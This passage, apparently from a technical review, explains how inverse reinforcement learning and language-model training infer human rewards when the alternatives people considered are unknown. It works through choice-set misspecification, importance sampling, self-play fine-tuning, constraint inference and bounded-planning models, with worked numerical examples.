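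The problem is worse when a language model already gives popular answers, because those answers then compete with one another. If people choose among three responses and a fraction z of the model's responses are the kind most people prefer, Xu and colleagues' formula implies that the learned reward favours the other kind whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + z)/3. When z is 0.9, this happens even with a 63% majority.

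Xu and colleagues tested the effect on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges and chose its own answers about 70% of the time. When each training comparison offered one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each comparison offered three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%.

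This test used a single question and simulated judges, so it doesn't show how large the error would be with human judges and ordinary prompts. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who is judging. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the language model to maximise it.

Some other training methods can fail even when people choose between only two responses. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to make a model give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. It uses the model's probability of producing each exact wording to predict which of two responses people will choose. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short idea that can be put in 10 ways, and 40% prefer a long one that can be put in 100. To match their choices, the model must make each wording of the short idea 1.5 times as likely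 as each wording of the long one. Because the long idea has ten times as many wordings, the model then expresses the short one only 13% of the time.

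## What happens when the assumed set of demonstrations is wrong

When a developer asks someone to pick the better of two responses, both people know what the options were. With most other kinds of feedback, the learner has to guess the options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a robot can interpret many kinds of human behaviour as a choice that tends to earn a high reward by the person's own standards, which they call reward-rational choice.

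To interpret feedback like this, the robot needs to know the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done instead. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory for the robot, because a reward function scores trajectories and can't score a sentence or the press of a button. The person then picks option c with probability

P(c from C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / sum over b in C of exp(β r(ψ(b)))

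This is the logit formula with an extra number, β, for how reliably she picks the best option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best option.

| What the person does | Choice set | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The one she picks |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she shows |
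| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned trajectory, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | What the robot had done so far, followed by standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | The average of all trajectories that fit her words |

Only the comparison shows her the options. In the other cases the robot has to assume what they were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make it infer the wrong reward. Suppose a robot is scratching the floor and its owner doesn't switch it off. If she is watching, her inaction is some evidence that she doesn't mind. If she is in another room, she has no real choice, but a robot that assumes she can reach the switch will take her inaction as approval.

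### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues used this framework to measure how much harm a wrong choice set does when a robot learns from demonstrations. They simulated a person and a robot in four worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A path starts in the top left corner and ends when it reaches the goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, while lava and extra steps reduce the total. The robot knows the reward for the goal but has to infer how much the person dislikes lava and extra steps.

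The researchers collected every path that would be best under some possible reward function. They drew random pairs of sets from this collection, one for a simulated person to choose from and one that the robot assumed she chose from. The person always demonstrated the best path in her set. The robot then applied the logit formula to her demonstration twice, once with her true choice set and once with the assumed set, and planned a path from each resulting belief.

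Regret is the difference in her true reward between the two paths, so it is positive when the wrong set did harm and negative when it helped. The researchers also compared the entropy of the two beliefs. A robot is overconfident if its belief has less entropy than it would with the true set.

They sorted the errors by how the two sets overlapped and by whether the person could have shown the best path in either set. They left out cases where the person demonstrated a path missing from the assumed set, because the robot could detect those.

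| Assumed set, compared with the true one | Where the best path is | Mean regret | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | In both sets | 0.04 | Too high |
| Too large | In both sets | −0.04 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | In both sets | −0.001 | Too high |
| Too large | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 | Varied |

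The median regret was zero in every row, so in a typical case the wrong set didn't change the robot's belief enough to change which path it thought best. The averages differ because of a minority of bad cases, nearly all in the last row, where the average regret of 2.059 was about as large as the value of reaching the goal. A single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of that average. The simulations show that partly overlapping sets can be disastrous, but with only 24 cases per row, they are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

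### How a robot comes to believe the opposite of the truth

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is hard to control, and the best she can do is spill 75% of the coffee. A simplified version of this example shows how the robot's conclusion depends on the assumed set of demonstrations.

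Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible, with each quarter of the cup worth one unit of reward either way and β equal to 1. In fact she could only have spilled 75% or all of it. The logit formula gives these results:

| Amounts the robot thinks she could have spilled | Probability that she wants the cup upright |
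|---|---|
| 75% | 50% |
| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 73% |
| 50%, 75% or 100% | 50% |
| 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 27% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | 5% |

A robot that accounts for her limits concludes that she probably wants the cup upright, because she avoided the worse of two bad outcomes. A robot that assumes she could have spilled any amount gives an 88% probability to her wanting to spill the coffee, because she spilled more than she would have in most of the alternatives. More demonstrations make this error worse, and after three like the first, the probability is 99.8%.

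The last line of the table is the most misleading because it adds things she couldn't do and leaves out the one thing she rejected, so her demonstration is now the worst option in the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues identify this as the worst case for the logit formula and explain that only the last of their five errors allows it. In the other four, either the assumed set contains everything she could have done, including the rejected options that are worse than her demonstration, or her demonstration is the best path in both sets.

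In one of their examples, the simulated person can only choose between two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. A robot that assumes a larger set containing both paths correctly infers that she dislikes lava. But the set also contains shorter paths with the same amount of lava, so the robot wrongly concludes that she likes long journeys. If the assumed set contains no path that is longer or has more lava than hers, the robot concludes that she likes both lava and long journeys.

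### When errors cancel

The first three rows of the results have average regrets close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average must be exactly zero if the person would give the same demonstration from her true set as from the set the robot assumes, and if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur the other way round. Call the sets A and B, and let R(A) be the robot's score under the person's true reward when it interprets her demonstration using A. If A is her true set and the robot assumes B, regret is R(A) − R(B). If B is her true set and the robot assumes A, regret is R(B) − R(A). The two cases are equally likely, so their regrets cancel in the average.

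A wrong set can help the robot learn a person's preferences. Suppose she compares her path with five others, but the robot assumes she compared it with twenty. If her path is the best of all twenty-one, the robot is wrong about what she considered but right that she would prefer her path to the other twenty, so it may learn something true from the extra comparisons.

The theorem is of limited help in practice. IRL methods usually assume that the person could have shown any possible trajectory, so nearly all their errors are in the same direction and don't cancel out. The assumption that the person would give the same demonstration from either set also fails whenever the larger set contains something better than anything in the smaller one. This is probably common when people think up their own options, since they tend to consider only a few and miss some of the best.

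Freedman and colleagues included one such case, a fifth grid in which the simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because she takes "goal" to mean the place where a path should stop. The best path avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal, so she never considers it and demonstrates a long path through some lava. The robot assumes she considered the better path and rejected it. This produced a regret of 0.666, although the assumed set differed from hers by only one path. The robot was also less confident than it would have been with the true set, which gave it some sign that the demonstration was hard to explain.

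### The case for assuming too little

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that if a robot is bound to get the choice set wrong, it should assume too few options rather than too many. They are concerned with limited skill, so the choice set in their paper contains everything the person can demonstrate, whether or not she thinks of it.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator always shows the best trajectory in her set and that the robot knows this. The robot can then rule out any reward function under which another trajectory in the assumed set is better. If the assumed set lies inside her true set, the robot can never rule out her true reward, because a trajectory that is best in a large set is also best in any smaller set that contains it. In the worst case, the assumed set contains only her demonstration, so every reward function fits and the robot learns nothing.

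If the assumed set is too large, it may contain a trajectory that the demonstrator would have preferred but couldn't produce. The robot then rules out her true reward and can become certain of a false one. Jonnavittula and Losey consider this worse than learning nothing. That seems right if the robot can ask for help or leave the task alone, but it is less clear if the robot has to act anyway, since its prior beliefs can also be wrong.

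A robot could keep the assumed set small by including only the trajectories the person has shown it. Econometricians do something similar when they infer a shopper's choice set from her past purchases. But someone teaching a robot has little reason to show it what she is trying to avoid. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, and β is 5, the chance that she turns it upside down even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

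Their robot instead generates alternatives by making her demonstration worse or simpler. It adds small random errors to the movement and looks for similar movements that need fewer joystick inputs or fewer changes of input. It then assumes she could have done any of these but chose not to. Since most of the alternatives spill more coffee than she did, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

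Ten students at Virginia Tech tested the method by using a joystick to steer a robot arm with seven joints. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the researchers added random movements, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL, which assumed that the students could have demonstrated anything, and it produced better robot movements. It also beat a version that used only random errors as alternatives, and the students rated it above both.

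These tasks favoured the method because the researchers had designed the controls so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted. Suppose instead that someone tilts the cup because she wants to pour out three quarters of the coffee. If the robot compares her movement with sloppier ones that spill even more, it may infer that she was trying not to spill any. The proof guarantees that the robot won't rule out her true reward, but not that it will rate that reward the most likely.

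### Do the two studies disagree about confidence?

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that assumes too many options is overconfident and one that assumes too few is underconfident. Freedman and colleagues found the reverse in simulations. Both papers measure confidence by entropy and compare the robot with one that knows the true choice set, so they measure the same thing.

The proof depends on the person never making a mistake. Under that assumption, each reward function either fits her demonstration or doesn't, and adding an option to the assumed set can only rule out more reward functions, so the robot's belief becomes more concentrated or stays the same.

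The robot in the simulations used the logit formula, which allows for mistakes. Adding an option to the set makes the person's demonstration less probable under every reward function, because the denominator grows. But the robot's belief depends on the ratios between those probabilities, which can move closer to 1. In the coffee example, a robot that knows the true set is 73% sure that she wants the cup upright. If it adds a 50% spill to the assumed set, it can't tell what she wants. If it adds every smaller spill, it becomes 88% sure of the wrong answer. An assumed set that is too large can therefore make the robot less or more confident.

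An assumed set that is too small can also make the robot either underconfident or overconfident. If the robot leaves out the full spill, it learns nothing from her demonstration, so it is underconfident. But suppose she could also have made a second movement almost identical to the one she showed, spilling the same 75%. With the complete set, the robot would be 67% sure that she wants the cup upright. If it leaves out the near-copy, it is 73% sure, which is overconfident.

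Both findings can therefore be correct, but neither is a general rule for robots that use the logit formula. Jonnavittula and Losey also ran simulations with people who made mistakes, and robots that assumed too many options were overconfident there too. This may be because their Bayesian IRL robot assumed that people could demonstrate anything, as in the fifth line of the coffee table, while the oversized sets in the other study were random selections of paths.

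The practical advice conflicts as well. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, since this makes the disastrous partial overlap less likely. Their results support that advice when the person could have shown the best path, where an oversized set had a mean regret of −0.04. When she couldn't, an oversized set had a mean regret of 0.228, compared with 0.04 for a set that was too small. With 24 cases in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they fit the argument for assuming too small a set when people are likely to lack the best option.

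Which options the robot adds seems to matter more than how many. If the person always picks the best option in her set, adding one she never thought of rules out her true reward only if she would have preferred it to what she chose. The robot can't reliably tell which options those are without already knowing what she prefers.

### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable

Overlooking an option is one of many ways people can differ from the model an observer uses to interpret them. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which of these differences matter. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were correct, and ask whether that reward function is good enough when the model is wrong.

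They use two standards for "good enough". Under the strict one, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Under the looser one, the two rewards only need to have the same best policies. That is enough for a robot that can follow one of those policies in the same environment.

The Boltzmann model, which Bayesian IRL uses, meets the strict standard only if its sole error is the value of the temperature parameter β. If the observer assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, the inferred rewards are twice as large as the true ones but still rank every policy correctly. Any other error changes the ranking of policies for some reward function. Maximum causal entropy IRL likewise meets the standard only if its sole error is the weight it gives to randomness.

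The looser standard allows the Boltzmann model many more errors. The model meets it as long as the person's most likely actions in each state are the best ones, however the remaining probabilities are distributed. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour allows no error, even under this standard. It can be used to infer only which actions are best, and that inference is wrong if the person's actions differ from those the model predicts.

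The customer in the earlier example picks jam B over jam A two-thirds of the time when she sees both, but she sometimes overlooks B. If she notices B on 80% of her visits, she buys it on 53% of them. An observer who assumes that she always sees both will correctly infer that she prefers B, but will estimate the difference in utility as 0.13 instead of the true 0.69. If she notices B on fewer than three-quarters of her visits, he will wrongly infer that she prefers A.

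The Boltzmann model gives every action some chance of being chosen, so strictly speaking it rules out an agent who never considers some option. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat the missing action as merely very unlikely. If that action is a bad one, the observer will probably exaggerate how bad it is but still identify the best option. If it is the best option, the observer will fail to identify it as the best.

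An overlooked option can also distort earlier decisions, even when the person considered every option immediately available. Suppose a driver can turn right and cross a bridge, which takes 30 minutes, or turn left towards a second junction. If she turns left, the whole trip takes 20 minutes through a tunnel or 40 on the ordinary road. She has never heard of the tunnel, so she usually turns right. She considered both turns at the first junction, so an observer with a perfect record of her thoughts there would find no option missing. But if he assumes that she knew about the tunnel, he will look for a reason why she dislikes the left turn, and may conclude that she enjoys bridges.

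In effect, the person is planning with a different map of where actions lead from the observer's. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee even the looser standard if the observer is wrong about where actions lead or how much the person discounts later rewards. That proof required the best policies to match exactly, so it left open whether a small error in the map would cause only a small error in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and find that even a mild error in the map or the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the reward.

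Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can have this effect under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. But the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything they could do, so a slight change in their behaviour can reverse their apparent preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are probably rare and that an observer could reasonably exclude them.

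These results cover what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function, so a model that fails the test may still work well for many people. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

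## Reward learning that models or samples the unseen alternatives

The denominator of the logit formula sums over every alternative. An observer can calculate it for a small road map, but not for a robot arm with seven joints, which can move in more ways than any computer could list. Researchers have dealt with the missing alternatives by letting the learner generate them, inferring which ones were unavailable, and modelling how the demonstrator searched for them.

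### Alternatives a robot generates for itself

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, start from the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ)) / Z. The hard part is Z, the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories. The robot draws M trajectories from a distribution b that it controls and estimates

Z ≈ (1/M) × sum over the M samples of exp(R(τ)) / b(τ)

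Statisticians call this importance sampling. Dividing by b(τ) makes a trajectory count for less if the robot was likely to draw it.

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup in 100 ways, of which 10 keep it level, and a person values a level movement by 1 more than a tilted one. Under the logit formula, she demonstrates a level movement 23% of the time, because 10e / (10e + 90) is about 0.23. Now suppose half of the robot's samples are level movements. If it leaves out the weights, it treats level and tilted movements as equally numerous and infers that level movements are worse by 1.2. With the weights, it correctly infers that they are better by 1.

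The two answers differ by ln 9, or 2.2, the same correction McFadden's sampling method needed for the flats and houses. Dividing exp(R) by b is the same as subtracting ln b from the reward, so both methods adjust each option for how likely the analyst was to sample it. Finn and colleagues also found that they had to add the demonstrations to small batches of samples. Otherwise the robot could raise the reward of a demonstrated movement without limit, because that movement didn't appear in the estimated denominator.

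McFadden's method works with only two options per person if there are enough people, but guided cost learning approximates Z itself, so its samples have to cover the trajectories with high rewards. The best b would be proportional to exp(R), but R is what the robot is trying to learn, so the robot alternates between improving its estimate of R and improving b. It tries a few movements, re-estimates the reward from the demonstrations and everything it has tried so far, and adjusts its controller to earn more of that reward while keeping its movements varied. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that under the true reward, this ideal b is the distribution of the demonstrations. The robot ends up with both a reward and a controller that imitates the person. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*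 (2025) builds on the same approach.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a robot that people taught by guiding its arm. The robot learned to place a plate gently in a dish rack every time, whereas an earlier method that drew its samples from a fixed distribution never succeeded. In pouring almonds from one cup into another, the robot scored 84.7%, against 10% for the earlier method. But its score fell to 34% when it kept only the learned reward and planned the pouring again from scratch. They attribute this to the reward's tendency to account for the demonstrations only locally.

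In a simulation where the true distribution of movements was known, the learner without weights got the average movement about right but greatly overestimated how much the movements varied.

Correct weights remove the effect of the robot's own sampling, but not the effect of which options come to the demonstrator's mind. Suppose she values all 100 movements equally, but each level movement is e times as likely to come to mind as each tilted one. If she compares many ideas and chooses by logit, she again shows a level movement 23% of the time, and the robot again infers that she values level movements 1 unit more than tilted ones. This is the u + ln q result for self-generated options. More samples improve the robot's estimate of what she could have done, but they don't show which movements she considered.

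If the robot could generate movements as she does, drawing its alternatives from q, the distribution of her own ideas, it could estimate the denominator of her choice probabilities without weights. In the example, 23% of both its samples and her demonstrations would be level, so it would correctly infer that she is indifferent. Guided cost learning needs the weights only because it assumes that she chose from every possible movement.

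### Written demonstrations for language models

Developers often have many examples of good answers but no record of what the writers rejected. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a language model to make the written answers more probable. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, instead look for a reward that would lead a model to write such answers. They assume that the model maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. As before, this gives

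p(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The log probability of a written answer y is therefore ln p_ref(y) + r(y)/λ − ln Z. If the learner adjusts the reward slightly, ln Z changes by the average change in r/λ over the model's own answers. The effect on the log probability of the written answer is

(1/λ) × [change in r(written answer) − average change in r(model's own answers)]

The learner raises the reward of what the person wrote and lowers the reward of what it would have written itself. The calculation looks like training on human comparisons in which the person's answer always wins, although nobody has compared the two.

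In one test, Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons. The models then gave the preferred answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, which were left out of training. A model trained by ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected answers the higher probability. This is some evidence that a model's own answers can stand in for the ones people reject.

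*Self-play fine-tuning*, or SPIN, does this without a separate reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, pair each written answer y with an answer y′ from the current model. They then train a new model to minimise

ln(1 + exp(−D)), where D = λ ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − λ ln(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))

This is the usual loss for fitting the logit formula to a comparison that y won. The reward of an answer is λ times the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes it. The new model then generates the answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model is flexible enough, each round gives

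p_new(y) is proportional to p_old(y) × (p_data(y)/p_old(y))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of written answers. Suppose writers give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, while the model starts by giving A 20% of the time. With λ equal to 2, its share of A rises to 38% after one round and 49% after two, and keeps approaching 60%. Once it gets there, a written answer and a generated one are equally likely to be A, and the model has nothing left to learn from comparing them.

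Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same collection of answers. SPIN raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. After two rounds, the model did better than a version trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. When Li and colleagues ran SPIN on the same starting model, two rounds added 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 in the original paper. Their own method, which includes SPIN as a special case, reached 61.03 in its best setting, compared with 61.02 for SPIN.

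These scores show that the training helps, but they are weak evidence about human preferences. The "human" answers in the SPIN experiment came from a dataset generated with OpenAI's models. Even if people had written the answers, the reward would depend on what the learner wrote at the start. Suppose people like rhymed and unrhymed birthday messages equally, but rhymes seldom come to mind, so they write them 10% of the time. A learner whose reference model rhymes 1% of the time will infer that rhymes are better by 2.4, while one whose reference model rhymes half the time will infer that they are worse by 2.2.

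The general formula, for writers who compare many ideas and choose by logit, is

ln(p_data(y)/p_ref(y)) = u(y) + ln q(y) − ln p_ref(y) + a constant

The learner recovers u only if its reference model generates each kind of answer as often as the writers think of it. Training the reference model on what people write doesn't achieve this, because their writing already reflects their choices among the ideas they had. Training it on their first ideas might come closer.

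### Critics that recognise a reference answer

More recent methods train a language model as a critic. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the critic sees an expert's answer next to the learner's and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. An earlier version showed the critic one answer at a time, but as the learner improved, the critic's verdicts became closer to random guesses and training became unstable. Compared with the best baselines that had no automatic way to check answers, the method improved accuracy by 13.7% on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2% on mathematics questions. It also improved the win rate against expert poems by 19.1%, with GPT-5 as the judge.

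In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a separate judge to estimate the probability that a single answer came from the reference set. That probability is the learner's only reward. On multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, the method matched training with an exact checker when the judge was capable enough and training lasted long enough. On the coding puzzle, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge eventually did better than training with the checker.

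These tasks have correct answers, so a learner can succeed without knowing anything about the writers' preferences. In another experiment, which had no correct answer, Bou and colleagues asked a model to write a credible abstract for a research paper, without naming a field, and gave the judge only medical and biomedical abstracts as references. The model learned to write biomedical abstracts. Its reward favoured medicine over physics because the researchers had chosen those references. An observer who took this reward to be the abstract writers' utility would conclude that they had weighed a physics paper against a medical one and preferred the medical one.

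Both methods train the learner to reason before it answers, but they give it only the experts' final answers, so any answers the experts considered and rejected are missing. Cai and colleagues note that many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and summing over all of them is impractical. The learner finds some reasoning that produces expert-like answers, but this reasoning may not resemble the experts' own.

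Ordinary fine-tuning can also be seen as reward learning. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that it is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method and implicitly learns a reward for every token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. They extracted this reward and used it to improve models' scores on following instructions. But a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and be useful for training without being what the writers of the training text valued.

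### Inferring which options were unavailable

Someone who doesn't copy a chatbot's answer may dislike it or may have stopped reading before reaching it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two obstacles to learning rewards from actions such as copying: there are no definite negative examples, and the observed feedback is a biased selection. The method sorts examples into hidden groups by how the feedback arose, so missing feedback need not count as dislike. But it assumes that copying always shows approval.

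For demonstrations, a learner can go further and infer which actions were impossible or forbidden. In 2020, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed maximum likelihood constraint inference. They assume that the observer already knows the reward but not the constraints. If C is a set of constraints, the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ given C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if C allows τ, and 0 otherwise

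where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over the allowed trajectories. Since the observer knows R, adding a constraint doesn't change the numerators of the demonstrations. It only makes the denominator smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out anything the person did.

With no limit on the number of constraints, the method would forbid everything she hadn't demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider simple constraints, such as a square of the grid that nobody may enter. Their algorithm adds whichever constraint removes the most probability, and repeats until another would barely improve the fit. They tested it in simulated grids and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

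Suppose a driver can take a tunnel, a bridge or an ordinary road, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the logit formula, she should take the tunnel 67% of the time. If she never takes it in ten trips, the observed trips are about 57,000 times as probable if the tunnel is closed to her as they are if it is open, so an observer using this method will conclude that it is closed.

But the formula would be the same if she had never heard of the tunnel, because an option she doesn't think of also contributes nothing to the denominator. More trips of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations. If the observer starts out thinking it 50 times as likely that she doesn't know about the tunnel as that it is closed to her, he should still think so after a thousand trips without the tunnel.

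She may also dislike tunnels. If her true reward for the tunnel is −3, there is an 88% chance that she will avoid it on all ten trips. The method excludes this explanation by assuming that the observer knows her reward. If he doesn't, a constraint is hard to distinguish from a strong dislike, because the probability of choosing an option approaches zero as its reward falls.

How a navigation system should help her depends on which explanation is right. If she doesn't know about the tunnel, the system should suggest it. If the tunnel is closed to her, the system should never send her there. If she dislikes tunnels, it should avoid this one unless the alternatives are much worse. The system could find out which is true by telling her about the tunnel, or by observing what she does when the other routes become very slow, since someone who merely dislikes tunnels will eventually use one.

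Later methods relax some of the original assumptions. In 2021, Shehryar Malik and colleagues used neural networks to learn constraints in more complex environments, and found that the constraints could transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards. In 2023, Ashish Gaurav and colleagues allowed soft constraints, which the agent has to satisfy only on average. This helps when a person occasionally does something she usually avoids, since a single trip through the tunnel would rule out a hard constraint against using it.

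Konwoo Kim and colleagues, also in 2023, combined demonstrations of different tasks to avoid forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. If a person avoids part of the kitchen while making coffee, she may have no reason to go there. If she avoids it during every task, even when crossing it would be quicker, a shared constraint becomes more plausible, but so does a habit of overlooking that part of the room. The method works best for constraints that apply to everyone, such as a wall, because an observer can check whether other people avoid the same place.

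### Inferring which skills a person chooses among

An observer can also infer which options a person considers. Cundy and Filan model people as choosing among a few familiar skills as well as single steps. For example, a taxi driver might know how to get to her workplace without thinking about each turn. To reach a passenger one block past it, she drives to work and then goes one block further, even if another route would be better.

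The observer sees the agent's turns but not which skills she used. So he lists every way of dividing the journey into skills and single steps, calculates how likely she was to choose each sequence, and adds up the probabilities. If he also doesn't know which skills she has, he repeats this for each set she might have and averages the results, weighted by his prior beliefs about the sets.

Cundy and Filan tested this in a grid of 25 squares, where their method had to infer which squares were free for a simulated driver to enter. They listed 16 places the driver might know how to reach and assumed she knew at most three, which leaves about 700 possible sets. After five journeys, their method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for standard Bayesian IRL. When their method was told in advance which places she knew how to reach, it kept giving the true reward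 a high probability as it saw more journeys, while the standard method gave it a lower and lower one.

Another test of the model used Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a target. The observer sees the first few clicks and guesses which of two articles is the target. Standard Bayesian IRL was right 62% of the time, and adding skills raised this to 66%. The best model assumed that players knew how to reach around 150 articles, such as "United States" and "Europe".

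The improvement for real players is modest, and the observer knew the links between all the articles. It also didn't infer each player's skills, but used the same set for everyone, based on the most common articles in the data. Even this model is hard to scale, since the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

### Planners who stop early

People often act before they have worked out a complete plan. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent who searches for a random length of time, carries out the partial plan she has found, and then searches again. The observer knows how the search works and considers many hypotheses at once, each with a possible goal and a plan for reaching it. As the agent acts, the observer discards hypotheses that predicted different actions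 and extends the remaining plans only when they run out.

Such an observer can recognise a goal from a failed attempt to reach it. Suppose a woman wants either a blue gem, which is behind one locked door, or a red gem, which is behind two, and she picks up only one key. An observer who assumes that she plans the whole route might expect her to pick up only one key 95% of the time if she wants the blue gem and 5% of the time if she wants the red one. Starting from even odds, he would conclude that the probability she wants the red gem is 5%. But suppose half of all searches stop before they reach the second door, and anyone who stops there plans as if one key were enough. She would then pick up only one key half the time when she wants the red gem, so the probability that she wants it is 34%.

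Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on several tasks, including puzzles with doors, keys and gems. It inferred goals from both successful and failed attempts more accurately than Bayesian IRL did. The model started with a short list of possible goals and the rules of each puzzle, so it didn't need to work out which gems a person might want or what a key does.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, published in 2023 by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, learns how far people plan at the same time as it learns what they want. It assumes that

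P(a in s) = sum over k of P(k) × P(a in s, given the reward and k steps of planning)

where k is the agent's planning budget. This has the same form as Manski's formula, with budgets in place of choice sets. It has far fewer unknowns, because the planning algorithm determines what an agent with a given budget will consider. An agent who considers ten options in a known order has only ten possible budgets.

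A driver turns right towards the bridge on 70% of mornings, although a tunnel beyond the next junction on the left would be quicker. She might be planning only one junction ahead on those mornings. Under the ordinary logit model, her choices would instead imply that she prefers the right turn by 0.85 units of utility. If the council signposts the tunnel at the first junction, the budget model predicts that she will start using the tunnel, while an observer who thinks she dislikes the left turn will expect no change.

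Jacob and colleagues applied the model to routes through mazes, to what people say when describing something to a partner, and to human chess games. It predicted behaviour as well as or better than models that add random errors to the best decision. The budgets it inferred also made sense, and were larger for stronger chess players. Chess is a favourable case because the observer knows what both players want and which moves are legal.

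These models come closer than the other methods to describing self-generated options, because the options an agent considers depend on how she searches, and her search can depend on her goal. An observer who used them to study how someone spends free evenings would need to know how one idea leads her to another, how she judges an idea before thinking it through, and when she stops searching. The experiments on dinners and months partly answer the second question by suggesting that people use an option's general value to bring candidates to mind. But the planning models build options from known moves, and nobody has a list of moves that would generate options as varied as making a phone call, watching a film and working on an unfinished manuscript.

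### Comparing searches across several environments

An observer can sometimes learn about a person's values without knowing how she searches. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) study an agent who gathers uncertain information and decides when to stop and act. The observer sees what she did and what the true situation was, but not the information she gathered. He watches her in several environments that penalize mistakes differently, while her way of gathering information and the penalty for gathering it stay the same.

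The observer checks only whether the strategy the agent used in each environment would have done at least as well there as the strategies she used in the others, because he can't compare it with every possible strategy. Suppose she makes a quick check in environment A, which costs 1 and leaves a 20% chance of a mistake, and a longer check in environment B, which costs 3 and leaves a 5% chance. The longer check costs 2 more and lowers the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about 13.3. If she is choosing well, a mistake must cost at most that much in A and at least that much in B.

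As with sufficient sets in the study of chocolate purchases, the observer compares what the agent does only with other things she has done, so he doesn't have to guess what else she considered. The method gives a range of possible costs, which narrows as he sees more environments. It can't show that she missed a better strategy, because the comparison includes only strategies she has used. It also assumes that she searches the same way in every environment. That assumption is difficult when she generates her own options, because different situations may bring different ideas to mind.

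### Can behaviour separate values from planning?

All these methods assume something about the planner before they infer a reward. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that an observer can't learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour using only a preference for simple explanations.

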